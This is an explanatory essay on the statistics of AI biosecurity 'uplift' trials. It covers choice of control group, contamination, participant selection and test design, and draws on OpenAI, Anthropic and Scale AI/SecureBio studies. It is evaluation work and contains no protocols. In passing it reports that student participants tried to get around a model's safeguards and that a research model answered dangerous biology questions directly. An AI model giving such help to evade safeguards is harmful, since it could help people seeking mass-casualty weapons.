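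Uplift researchers should follow only part of this approach to matching. Lawson and colleagues want to separate the effect of ChatGPT itself from the effect of the kind of help it provides, so they ask for control students to get similar help from another source. A biosecurity team wants to know what people could do with the AI that they couldn't do without it. If a novice working alone would have no tutor, giving the control group one would hide the effect the team wants to measure. Both groups should still have the same amount of time and preparation, as they did in the Active Site trial.

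### Five controls and the questions they answer

*Short-Term Gains, Long-Term Gaps* (2025) shows how the measured benefit of AI depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use. On one task in this experiment with about 120 people, the group with no tools averaged 47.7 points. People with an electronic textbook averaged 60.8, people with Google 66.6, and people with ChatGPT 67.9. ChatGPT's advantage was therefore about 20 points over no tools, 7 over the textbook and 1 over Google. The standardised effect size was about 1.0 against no tools and less than 0.1 against Google. On another task, none of the differences between the groups was significant.

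The experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed had seen a similar variety of controls in uplift trials, including basic internet search, non-AI tools, other software and access to human experts. One expert gave the example of Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Programmers already had autocomplete before Copilot came out, so those working without Copilot still have some help.

A trial of a new model could use any of the controls in the table below. The scores are invented. The AI group has the internet and the new model, and averages 66 marks out of 100. The standard deviation is 20 in every group.

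| What the control group has | Control average | Uplift in marks | d | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 30 | +36 | 1.8 | How much do the internet and the model together help someone who has neither? |
| Internet without AI | 50 | +16 | 0.8 | How much does the model add to what people could find without AI? |
| Internet and an open-weight model | 58 | +8 | 0.4 | How much does the model add to AI that nobody can withdraw? |
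| Internet and last year's model | 62 | +4 | 0.2 | How much does the upgrade add? |
| Internet and a human expert | 74 | −8 | −0.4 | Could the model take the place of a skilled adviser? |

A control group with no tools is rarely useful for judging misuse, since almost anyone who can reach a chatbot can also reach a search engine. The 36 marks also mix the effects of the AI and the internet. Researchers can avoid this by making the model the only difference in what the two groups can use.

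An internet-only control deals with that problem, but researchers still have to decide what counts as the internet. In the Active Site trial, both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. If the control group had been limited to textbooks, some of the apparent benefit of AI might have come from YouTube. Hong and colleagues banned messages, emails and forum posts, which left AI as the only source that could reply to a question that participants wrote in their own words. This setup is a reasonable model of someone who works alone and wants to avoid attention, but someone with a knowledgeable friend might gain less from the AI.

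An open-weight model is one anyone can download and run. Its developer can't take back the copies, and users can remove its safeguards. If a new model adds nothing to what open-weight models already offer, withholding it will do little to keep a dangerous ability out of reach. Comparing the new model with an open-weight one is only fair if the control group gets a good open-weight model and as much training in using it as the AI group gets with the new one. Otherwise, a developer could make its own model look dangerous, or a rival's look weak, by setting up the control group badly.

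Last year's model is the natural control for a decision about an upgrade. But if it is a closed model, its developer could still withdraw it or strengthen its safeguards, so the risk it poses could change. This comparison also needs about fifteen times as many people as the comparison with the internet, because d is 0.2 instead of 0.8. A team with 50 people in each group would probably find no significant uplift over last year's model, even if the new one were somewhat more dangerous.

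A human expert is a useful control if a group is held back by the difficulty of recruiting specialists. The result depends on how good the expert is and how many hours of advice each participant gets. A negative uplift is not necessarily reassuring, because an AI that is slightly worse than a specialist may still be a serious concern if thousands of people can use it at any hour, while very few could persuade a specialist to help them.

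So a statement that a model gives "significant uplift" is incomplete until the developer names the control condition, and so is a safety threshold. If the threshold in the invented trial were ten marks, the model would exceed it when compared with the internet but not when compared with either of the other models. The developer should choose the control before seeing the results. Otherwise it could pick whichever comparison gave the answer it wanted.

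### When the control group gets help from AI anyway

People in the control group may not stick to what the researchers allow. Contamination occurs when they use a forbidden AI tool themselves. Spillover occurs when the effects of AI reach them indirectly, for example because someone in the AI group tells them what worked. Almost anyone can open a chatbot on a phone, and one expert told Paskov and colleagues that cheating is a bigger worry than in drug trials, where people in the control group usually can't get hold of the drug.

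Suppose that AI raises the success rate on a task from 10% to 30%. If a quarter of the control group secretly use AI and get its full benefit, 15% of the control group will succeed. The trial will show a gain of 15 percentage points instead of 20, and a risk ratio of 2 instead of 3. In general, if a share c of the control group gets the full effect of AI, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by (1 − c). Contamination therefore moves the measured difference towards zero, whether AI helps or harms. Spillover normally does the same, since it makes the groups more alike. In a misuse trial where AI does help, this error makes the model look safer than it is.

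Researchers who know c can reverse the calculation. In this example, dividing the 15 points by 0.75 gives back the original 20. But this works only if participants report their AI use honestly and AI helps those who cheated as much as it helps people who use it openly. Excluding the cheaters is simpler but can introduce a different bias. If the weakest participants were the most likely to cheat, removing them would leave an unusually strong control group, and the uplift would again look too small.

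Active Site tried hard to keep the group without AI from using it. Participants used laptops and phones that the study provided, and the team blocked AI tools on these devices and on the network. The two groups worked in separate spaces, software recorded what participants used, and they were not allowed to study the tasks outside their sessions. Someone could still have gone home and asked a chatbot about a problem, or talked to a friend in the other group.

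The four people in the internet group who admitted to using AI said they used it in no more than a quarter of their sessions. They were about 5% of the group, so even if all four had received the full benefit of AI, the expected difference between the groups would have shrunk by only about 5%. So few participants finished that even four people could have affected the results, but the conclusions were the same without them. Some participants may have hidden their AI use. Unless many did, contamination is unlikely to explain why the trial didn't find a large uplift.

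Stricter enforcement can make a trial less realistic. Experts told Paskov and colleagues that long trials in realistic settings are more exposed to contamination and spillover, while short trials in a controlled room may not resemble how people really use AI. Prizes for good performance can make participants try as hard as a motivated attacker would, but they also give the control group a reason to cheat. One suggestion was an amnesty at the end, when participants could admit to breaking the rules without penalty. This is easy to do and seems worthwhile in every trial, though some participants may still not admit what they did.

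### When people won't work without AI

An AI-free control also requires people willing to be in it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that such people had become hard to find among software developers. In an earlier trial, METR had found that AI slowed experienced developers down. It started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part before. The developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task.

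More developers than before refused to take part in METR's study because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that might take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Another finished none of the tasks on which METR forbade AI.

These choices probably removed many of the cases in which AI would have helped most. In the remaining data, AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and 4% for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, but that the trial is only very weak evidence of how large. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so AI was not the only reason for the developers' reluctance.

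An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated how much benefit this selection could be hiding. It used assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a large benefit and arrived at a speed-up of about 20%, compared with about 6% in the trial overall. It does not present the 20% as a best guess, but the difference shows that the choice of who and what to include could matter more than the effect the trial measured.

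METR is considering setting the tasks itself, so that developers couldn't hold any back, or running shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay. It could also assign each developer to work either with or without AI for the whole trial. That would reduce the problem of withheld tasks, but more developers might decline to take part, because some would have no AI at all. METR also plans to look at evidence that doesn't come from trials, such as records of how developers use AI in their normal work.

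Biology trials avoid part of this problem because the researchers set the tasks. In the Active Site trial, 12 people in the internet group and 13 in the AI group left early or missed too many sessions. But these figures don't show who chose not to apply. If people who rely heavily on AI avoid trials in which they might have to work without it, the sample will contain fewer of the people with the most to gain from it. As more people come to depend on AI for study and work, this may become as much of a problem in biology as in programming.

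### A baseline that keeps moving

The internet group in the Active Site trial used a version of the internet that most people no longer have, because ordinary search pages now include AI summaries. Blocking AI tools also doesn't remove online text that people wrote with AI's help. Someone who has always asked a chatbot may also be worse at searching than a similar person was in 2020. A control group of such people would do badly without AI, and the uplift would look larger than it would for people used to working without it.

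Letting the control group use last year's model is the right comparison for some decisions, since withholding a new model prevents only the harm it would add to what people can already do. But a series of such comparisons can conceal a large increase in risk. Suppose that 5% of novices can complete a dangerous task with the internet alone, and that each year's model multiplies the previous year's success rate by 1.3. If the developer's rule calls for extra safeguards when a model multiplies the control group's success rate by 1.5 or more, no year's model would trigger it, even as the success rate keeps rising.

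| Model | Success rate | Risk ratio against the previous year | Risk ratio against no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.0% | – | – |
| Year 1 | 6.5% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Year 2 | 8.5% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Year 3 | 11.0% | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Year 4 | 14.3% | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Year 5 | 18.6% | 1.3 | 3.7 |

No model ever triggers the rule when compared with the year before, but the model released in year 2 does when compared with no AI. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem. The problem gets worse with several developers, because each can use the others' latest models as the baseline, so every release makes the next one easier to justify.

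Paskov and colleagues distinguish the control condition, the comparison group inside a trial, from the baseline, the reference point for comparing results across trials or over time. The two can differ. For example, a team could use last year's model as the control for a release decision and include a smaller AI-free group as a fixed baseline. If too few people will work without AI, the team could use the AI-free results from an earlier trial with similar enough tasks and recruitment, but that comparison is weaker because participants aren't randomly assigned between the two groups.

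Developers should also publish the AI group's success rate, which doesn't depend on what the control group was doing. If nearly 19% of novices can complete a dangerous task with AI, that is concerning whether the figure for last year's model was 14% or 5%.

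## Who takes part, and how their spread changes the result

Even the AI group's success rate depends on who is in the trial. The choice of participants can change how widely scores spread, which changes d even if the AI adds the same number of marks for everyone. It can also change how many marks the AI adds.

### The same gain in a narrower group

Suppose one of Simpson's bean farmers picks only plants whose young beans are all about the same length, and the other picks plants at random. The fertiliser adds the same length in both trials, but the first farmer divides it by a smaller standard deviation and gets a larger d. Studying people who are more alike than the wider population is called range restriction, and it raises d in the same way, by shrinking the spread of scores.

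Education researchers restrict the range of scores whenever they run a trial in one ability set. Simpson simulated a year group split into four sets by an earlier test, whose marks had a correlation of 0.7 with marks on the study's own test. The treatment raised every pupil's score by the same amount, which gave a d of 0.5 across the whole year. Over 10,000 simulated trials, the average d was about 0.65 in the top or bottom set and about 0.7 in either middle set.

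A short derivation gives almost the same numbers. Measure both tests in units of the whole year's standard deviation, so that each has a variance (the standard deviation squared) of 1. If the correlation between the tests is r, a share r² of the variance in the study's test goes with differences on the earlier test, and the remaining 1 − r² has nothing to do with them. Setting removes some share k of the variance in the earlier test and leaves the unrelated part alone. Within one set, the variance of the study's test is therefore

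r²(1 − k) + (1 − r²) = 1 − r²k

The standard deviation is the square root of this. Since the gain in marks hasn't changed,

d in the set = d in the whole year ÷ √(1 − r²k)

If marks follow a bell curve, k is about 0.76 for the top or bottom quarter, where a few pupils are far ahead of or behind the rest. It is about 0.96 for a middle quarter, which has a limit on both sides. With r = 0.7:

| Group | k | Standard deviation, √(1 − r²k) | d |
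|---|---|---|---|
| Whole year | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Top or bottom set | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Either middle set | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Selection inflates d more when the earlier test and the outcome are more strongly correlated. Mathematics marks at 14 and 16 in the UK correlate at about 0.85, and Simpson estimates that a trial within a single set would then overstate d by about 50% in an outer set and 75% in a middle one. Selection can at most remove all of the variance in the earlier test, so it can't multiply d by more than 1/√(1 − r²), which is 1.4 when the correlation r is 0.7. Selection alone could double d only if r were about 0.87 or higher. Range restriction is therefore unlikely to explain a fivefold gap between two trials by itself, though it could add to the effects of a weaker control or an easier test.

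Range restriction can also lead researchers to the wrong explanation. In 2010 Li and Ma found that computer technology had larger effects on mathematics in studies of pupils with special needs, and concluded that it helped those pupils more. Simpson points out that the pupils in those studies may simply have been more alike. Researchers could tell which explanation was right from the gain in marks on a common test, but not from d. They could correct for range restriction by running the formula backwards, but they rarely have good estimates of r and k.

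Selection can also lower d. One of Simpson's examples of an inflated effect is a study that analysed only pupils with grades in the top or bottom quarter of their class. Analysing the two groups separately would raise d. But pooling them makes the sample more varied than an ordinary class, so k is negative and a d of 0.5 would fall to about 0.42. An uplift team that pooled PhD biologists with first-year students would lower its d in the same way.

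Reporting the gain in marks avoids the problem because it doesn't involve dividing by the standard deviation, but success rates still depend on the spread. In the earlier example with a pass mark of 90, AI raised the average from 50 to 60 marks and the pass rate from 2.3% to 6.7%. If the standard deviation were 10 instead of 20, the same gain in marks would raise the pass rate from 0.003% to just 0.13%, and a trial of any practical size would probably have no passes in either group. The narrower sample would double d, from 0.5 to 1.0, but miss the few successes that a biosecurity team most wants to know about. Admitting only people with almost no laboratory experience, as Active Site did, therefore gives a cleaner comparison but leaves out the people closest to succeeding.

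### When the gain itself differs

Reporting results in marks doesn't solve the problem that gains can differ between groups. If AI adds 15 marks for specialists and five for beginners, a trial of specialists will correctly report 15, but that figure will overstate the gain for beginners. Converting one gain into the other requires data on both groups.

Beginners might gain more from AI access because they have more to learn, and a model can supply basic knowledge that specialists already have. But specialists might gain more because they ask better questions and are more likely to notice a wrong answer. A study can test this by randomly assigning AI access within each group, using the same model and test for both, and comparing the two gains. For a given total number of participants, the margin of error on the difference between the two gains is twice as wide as the margin on the overall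 gain, so detecting a difference as large as the overall gain takes four times as many participants.

An early trial came close to this design. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested GPT-4, now several generations old, with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group, chosen at random, had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone worked on five written tasks about different stages of creating a biological threat. Graders who didn't know which participants had used the model scored the answers on a ten-point scale.

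| | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Background | PhD and professional laboratory experience | At least one university biology course |
| Model | Research version that answered dangerous questions directly | Standard version with its usual safeguards |
| Conversations with a refusal | About 1% | About 10% |
| Daily use of language models before the trial | Very few | Around half |
| Gain in accuracy | 0.88 points | 0.25 points |
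| Gain in completeness | 0.82 points | 0.41 points |

The experts gained more than three times as much accuracy as the students, but the two groups used different versions of GPT-4, so this doesn't show that expertise was the reason. OpenAI gave the less restricted version only to the experts, whom it monitored in person at a secure site. It noticed that the students spent a fair amount of time trying to get around the safeguards on theirs. The students were also more educated and experienced than intended, with a median age of 25. OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the groups.

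The groups were also too small to show whether experts or students gained more from the same model. If individual accuracy scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two gains would run from about −0.5 to 1.8, so students might have gained more.

### The dispute over OpenAI's significance threshold

OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", and that none of the differences was statistically significant. It tested each measure on each task separately for experts and students, then applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, the usual threshold of 5% becomes 0.5%. The correction guards against false positives. Someone who runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one "significant" result even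 if there are no real effects.

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the correction was a mistake because it suits researchers who try many tests without a clear hypothesis, while OpenAI had one obvious question, whether access to the model made people more accurate. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy. As Walsh (2024) explained, the correction therefore determined whether the trial counted as evidence that a chatbot could help someone create a biological threat.

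Marcus is right about the main test. A strict threshold reduces false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss, and in a safety trial a missed effect is usually the worse error. OpenAI made the same point when it wrote that standard methods are poorly suited to a test meant to give early warning. Before the trial, it could have named total accuracy as its primary outcome, as Active Site later did with its core sequence of tasks. It could then have tested total accuracy without a correction.

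Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. He noted that on each of the five tasks, more experts reached a score of 8 with GPT-4 than without it, and compared this to five coin flips all coming up tails, which has a probability of 1 in 32. But the same people did all five tasks, so the results aren't independent. A few unusually good biologists in the GPT-4 group could have raised its results on every task. He also pointed out that on one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score, compared with one of the 25 without it. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a split at least this favourable to GPT-4 about 17% of the time.

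Settling the dispute about significance wouldn't show whether a gain of 0.88 points matters. OpenAI said it didn't know what size of gain would be dangerous. Marcus recommended a larger trial of experts with a single test registered in advance, which would at least have given a more precise estimate.

### Anthropic's trials with PhD-level scientists

Anthropic has run several trials with PhD-level scientists who have no background in weapons or defence work. For Claude Mythos Preview, released in 2026, Anthropic asked biologists to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology task that other scientists had already published. Each biologist had 16 working hours. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the procedure.

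| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Days allowed | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | – | 4.0 |

The protocols written with Mythos Preview were significantly better than those from a control group of six biologists who had only the internet. The trial's four groups total 33, but only 28 were people. No participant produced a complete protocol. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 failures would be notable, and the Mythos Preview group did not come close to meeting that threshold.

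People who used Opus 4.6 had more critical failures than people who used the older Opus 4.5. The newer model may have been less helpful on this task. But the Opus 4.5 group also had an extra day to spread out its hours, and with ten people in each group, two or three stronger biologists could explain much of the difference. The earlier trial had its own control group of 11. It would be safer to compare each model's users with the control group from their own trial than with each other, provided the control groups were large enough.

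Mythos Preview did about as well alone as with a PhD biologist, although it had extra tools when it worked alone. The biologists may have added little to the model's work on this written task. If so, people with less training might have produced similar protocols with it, and a PhD would have mattered mainly in the control group.

Other exercises give conflicting impressions of who benefits most. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least, though one cautioned that people may fail to recognise errors outside their own field. For the later Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic compared seven PhD chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. It found significant uplift, but also that the model did better scientific work for users with more expertise. In tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model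 were more likely to catch its errors, while others carried them forward, which supports the expert's caution. Someone who can't see the mistakes in a plan will probably overestimate how much the model has helped, so a participant's own opinion is a poor measure of uplift.

Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5 could make up for a lack of specialist knowledge. Six biologists, each working with an expert in language models, planned how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three specialized in plant disease or a related field, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, two specialist teams scored slightly higher than three generalist teams, but the graders couldn't reliably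 tell the two groups' work apart.

No team in these exercises worked without AI, so the results don't show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. It might have been small on this task, since the generalist biologists also had PhD-level training. With two or three teams on each side, a moderate advantage could also have gone unnoticed. The results are still a reason not to assume that specialists will always be far ahead of other scientists who use the same model.

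### Stand-ins for attackers

Researchers can't recruit people who intend to cause mass harm, so they use stand-ins. The practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed had relied on students, professionals and subject experts, whose motives and constraints differ from an attacker's. Most of these practitioners' studies used convenience samples, meaning people who were easy to reach, often through partner organisations or social media. One researcher studying legal work recruited law students because practising lawyers were too expensive.

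According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic contracted participants through SepalAI and Mercor for a trial in which people planned how to acquire a bioweapon. Both firms supply workers for AI development, so these participants were probably more used to chatbots than most people. Random assignment still makes the comparison fair within such a sample, but the result is hard to apply to anyone else.

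Safety rules make the sample less like the people the study is concerned about. OpenAI accepted only US citizens and permanent residents who passed a criminal background check and signed a confidentiality agreement. Dropping these checks would be irresponsible, but they favour law-abiding people with stable lives.

A real attacker may also try much harder than someone earning an hourly wage. More motivated participants would persist with the model and check its answers, but motivated people in the control group would also search for longer and find more without AI. A trial of half-hearted participants will therefore overstate uplift for a determined attacker if a chatbot mainly saves people from tedious searching, and understate it if the main benefit comes from long, careful use. This is a reason to offer prizes to both groups, even though prizes may tempt participants to cheat.

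Time limits may also affect the result. OpenAI allowed five hours, and only two of the 100 participants failed to finish. More time might still have made a difference, because people often stop once they have written an acceptable answer, whereas an attacker could spend months improving a plan.

Many trials also test people one at a time, although groups have carried out some past attacks. A team may already include someone with the knowledge that a model would supply, which would reduce the uplift. It may also include someone who is good at getting useful answers from a model, which would increase it. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to five teams, each with a PhD biologist, an expert in operations and an experienced user of language models. None produced a plan without critical gaps. Teams like these are more realistic than lone volunteers, but studying them takes more participants, because 15 people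 provide only five results.

### Skill with AI

One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that someone who had never used generative AI would probably show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning about it. A trial's result can therefore go out of date even if the model stays the same. If a model adds 20 marks for skilled users and five for everyone else, the average gain is 9.5 marks when 30% of people are skilled and 17 when 80% are.

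Researchers can measure participants' skill in advance, balance the groups by skill, and train everyone before the trial. Training is especially useful in a misuse trial, because an attacker would have time to learn. OpenAI taught participants how to get better answers from a language model and recognise its common errors. It found no relationship between prior use of such models and accuracy, although the sample was too small to rule one out.

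Some people don't use the tool even after training. A small share of OpenAI's GPT-4 group never used the model. If a fifth of the AI group ignores a model that adds ten marks for everyone else, the measured average gain will be eight marks. OpenAI argued that not using the model was realistic, since an attacker might also underrate AI. Counting these people is a fair way to estimate the effect of giving people access today, but a poor way to estimate what a determined person could achieve. One practitioner complained to Paskov and colleagues that uplift studies often mix up these two questions, and wanted researchers to separate how well people use AI now from how well they might use the same model after a few years of practice.

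Pairing each scientist with an expert user of language models, as Anthropic did in the crop exercise, comes closer to answering the second question. But one person with both kinds of skill might do better than two people who have to explain things to each other. Anthropic says that getting the best scientific work out of its models still takes considerable expertise in both the science and the models, and often several attempts. Trials of people with neither skill will therefore miss much of what a model can do.

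### Whether experts or novices matter more

Marcus read OpenAI's results as a sign that experts were the group to worry about, because few students reached a high score even with GPT-4, while experts seemed to benefit on every task. Experts should also be able to get dangerous help from a model before novices can, because they can ask precise questions and reject bad answers. A developer that waits for novices to succeed in a trial may discover the danger years too late.

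Past cases give this argument some support. People with graduate degrees led the biological weapons programme of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, and the FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence researcher had sent the anthrax letters of 2001. But the historical record may understate the danger from novices. Lack of skill may have stopped them from trying, or from getting far enough for anyone to notice, and AI could remove that barrier.

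Novices, however, far outnumber experts. Suppose that a country has 300 million people, of whom 200,000 have a PhD in biology, and that one person in a million would try to kill large numbers of people. The expected number of would-be attackers is then about 300 without the PhD and 0.2 with one. If AI raises an expert's chance of success from 10% to 30%, the expected number of successful attacks rises by 0.04. Raising novices' chance by 0.013 percentage points, or one extra success per 7,500 attempts, would have the same effect.

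The numbers are invented, and the assumption that experts and novices are equally likely to want to attack may be wrong. The calculation also leaves out how much damage each attack would do. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents that write and run code could let novices use specialised biological software, and could let experts test many more designs and perhaps find new hazards. An expert's attack might therefore be much worse than a novice's.

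Even so, by this calculation, a null result in a novice trial is weak reassurance. If one extra success in 7,500 attempts matters, a trial with 150 people has almost no chance of detecting it. As the population of novices grows, smaller uplifts become important, and a trial of ordinary size is less able to rule them out. Trials of experts are more useful as an early warning because experts start closer to success, so a trial of realistic size has a better chance of detecting a change.

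Developers need both kinds of trial because their thresholds refer to different people. Anthropic, for example, has one threshold for models that could help people with a basic technical background and another for models that could replace the scarce specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit. Developers can't tell whether a model crosses the first threshold from evidence that it helps PhD biologists, or whether it crosses the second from evidence that it doesn't help undergraduates. Researchers should keep results for the two groups separate, because an average over both would depend mainly on how many of each they recruited.

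Experts are hard to recruit in large numbers and differ widely in ability. One solution is a crossover trial, in which each person does one task with AI and a similar task without it, in random order. Comparing each person with themselves removes most of the variation between people. If scores on the two tasks correlate at 0.7, 15 experts in a crossover trial give about as precise an estimate as 100 experts split into two groups. The tasks have to be equally difficult, and people who use the AI first may apply what they learned from it to the second task.

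In a crossover trial, the choice of standard deviation can also inflate d. If AI adds ten marks and the standard deviation of scores is 20, d is 0.5. But researchers sometimes divide by the standard deviation of people's changes between the two tasks, which here would be about 15.5. That raises d to 0.65, about the same increase as Simpson found from studying only the top set.

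## Tests close to the treatment and tests close to the real task

Two trials with the same participants, AI and control condition can get different results if they test different things. A proximal measure closely matches what the treatment targets, and a distal measure tests the broader outcome that matters. Tes' *The EEF view* gives the example of a vocabulary programme, which will probably look very effective on a test of the words it taught. The same lessons would raise scores on a general reading test much less, because few of those words would come up in it.

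Simpson's bean farmers have this problem if the fertiliser works only on beans in direct sunlight. One farmer measures the beans that are easiest to reach, which are mostly in the sun, while the other also measures beans hidden under the leaves. The first farmer finds a larger gain, in centimetres as well as in d. Reporting results in their original units therefore doesn't help here, although it does help with range restriction.

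Suppose some lessons raise pupils' algebra scores by 8 marks out of 100 and do nothing for the rest of their mathematics. On an algebra test with a standard deviation of 20 marks, d is 0.4. On a general mathematics exam where algebra carries a quarter of the marks, the gain is only 2 marks out of 100. If that exam's standard deviation is 16 marks, d is about 0.13, even though the pupils learned the same amount.

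### How large the difference is in education

In *How methodological features affect effect sizes in education*, Cheung and Slavin (2016) found that effects were about twice as large on researchers' own tests as on other tests. The ratio was similar for small trials compared with large ones, and for published articles compared with unpublished reports. Small published trials often use the researchers' own tests, so a simple comparison of tests may partly reflect differences in trial size and publication status.

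Betsy Wolf and Erica Harbatkin (2023) tried to isolate the effect of the test, using a US government collection of education studies. According to EdCentral, their review covered 373 studies and 1,553 effect sizes. They separated tests written by the researchers or the programme's developers from independent ones, and divided the independent tests into broad tests of a whole subject and narrow tests of one part of it. Sims, Anders and colleagues, in *Experimental education research*, report median effects of 0.17 on the narrow tests and 0.10 on the broad ones. A narrow focus therefore seems to raise effects even when the test is independent.

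Effects were larger still on tests made by people who did have a stake. Study quality, how schools carried out the programme, and the type of pupils did not explain this. Wolf and Harbatkin concluded that the independent tests and the others measured largely different things. If so, a good result on one kind of test is weak evidence of a good result on the other.

The gap can be large within a single topic. Simpson cites a 2008 meta-analysis of critical thinking teaching by Abrami and colleagues. The average effect was 0.24 for the 91 results from standard tests and 0.53 for the 70 from other tests. A simple average of all 161 would be about 0.37, a poor prediction for either kind of test.

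Gilbert and Soland (2026), in *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, used answers to individual questions to study why researchers' own tests show larger effects than independent ones. Across 54 outcomes from 32 trials, the average effect was 0.10 on independent tests and 0.14 higher on researchers' own. The treatment's effect also varied more from question to question on the researchers' tests, but this accounted for only about 15% of the gap. In one vocabulary test, the effect was about 0.5 standard deviations on average but more than 3 for the word "settle", though the programme had reportedly not taught that word directly.

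Halpin's *Statistical Methods and Sensitivity Analyses* attributes much more of the gap to individual questions. It reports that the same intervention had an effect of 0.30 on researchers' tests and 0.05 on independent ones. About 68% of the difference came from gains on particular questions that would not carry over to other questions on the same subject. Gilbert and Soland mostly compared tests from different trials, so other differences between the trials may have obscured part of this pattern. Uplift researchers could check for the same problem by publishing results for each question or step, to show whether a few produced most of the uplift.

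### Longer tests

Adding questions to a test can raise d even if the new questions are no closer to the treatment. On a short test, a pupil's score depends heavily on luck, such as which topics come up. Luck accounts for less of the variation in scores on a longer test, so the same improvement in ability produces a larger d.

Suppose that the treatment raises the average mark on every question by the same amount and that the answers are independent, meaning that a pupil who does well on one question is no more likely to do well on another. Quadrupling the number of questions then quadruples the gain in total marks but only doubles the standard deviation, because good and bad luck partly cancel out, so d doubles.

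Real questions are correlated, since able pupils tend to do better on all of them. If every pair of questions has a correlation of r, the formula for a test of k questions is

d for k questions = d for one question × √(k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r))

For example, if d is 0.2 on a single question and r is 0.2, d on a 20-question test is 0.2 × √(20 ÷ 4.8), or about 0.41.

| Number of questions | d if answers are independent | d if r = 0.2 |
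|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| 80 | 1.79 | 0.44 |

When questions are correlated, lengthening a test from 5 to 20 questions raises d by 22%, and lengthening it from 20 to 80 raises d by 7%. However long the test is, d can't exceed 0.2 ÷ √0.2, or about 0.45.

Test length therefore matters less than some of Simpson's examples suggest. He compares a study that used 300 arithmetic tasks with one that used 15 multiple-choice questions, and expects the longer test to give a d well over twice as large if the studies are otherwise alike. But the reliability reported for the 300 tasks implies that the average correlation between them was below 0.01. If that correlation were 0.2, using the longer test would raise d by only about 12%.

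Test length doesn't explain why researchers' own tests show larger effects either. In the trials that Gilbert and Soland analysed, the researchers' tests had about half as many questions as the independent ones, which should have lowered d. The gap also remained after they corrected for measurement error. Test length also doesn't affect the average percentage of questions that people answer correctly, so it can't inflate an uplift result reported as accuracy.

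### The Scale AI and SecureBio trial

In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported a large benefit from AI on in silico tasks, which are outcomes of this kind. Most of the researchers worked at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, or SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. They used eight sets of tasks, including multiple-choice questions on laboratory problems, short written answers, coding and a virology assignment. Participants had an hour and a half for most multiple-choice questions and up to 13 hours for the virology assignment.

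Ten people without a science background answered the questions in six of the sets over two months. Several had degrees in subjects such as English, film or psychology. They alternated between working with and without AI, so each person served as their own comparison. Another 47 people, who had studied science or engineering and could program, did the coding and the virology assignment. Most did one task and were randomly assigned to do it with or without AI. The AI group could use several models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the control group could use the internet but not AI.

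Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. These are some of the average scores:

| Task | Time allowed | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting questions | 1.5 hours each | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Questions on working with human pathogens | 1.5 hours each | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| One of three coding tasks | 5 hours | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long virology assignment | 13 hours | 58.2% | 53.4% |

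Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate overall, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. But they label this an odds-ratio interval, and their adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of roughly three and a half, which is still a large uplift. The question sets provide weaker evidence than the number of questions suggests, because ten people supplied all the answers, and some had experience testing or prompting language models.

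Four of the question sets had scores from experts who worked without AI, and novices with AI beat the experts on three. On the virology questions, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. The experts did better on molecular biology, scoring 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices could spend an hour and a half or more. The comparison shows that a novice with AI and plenty of time can do better than an expert with much less time, which is still concerning because an attacker may have plenty of time.

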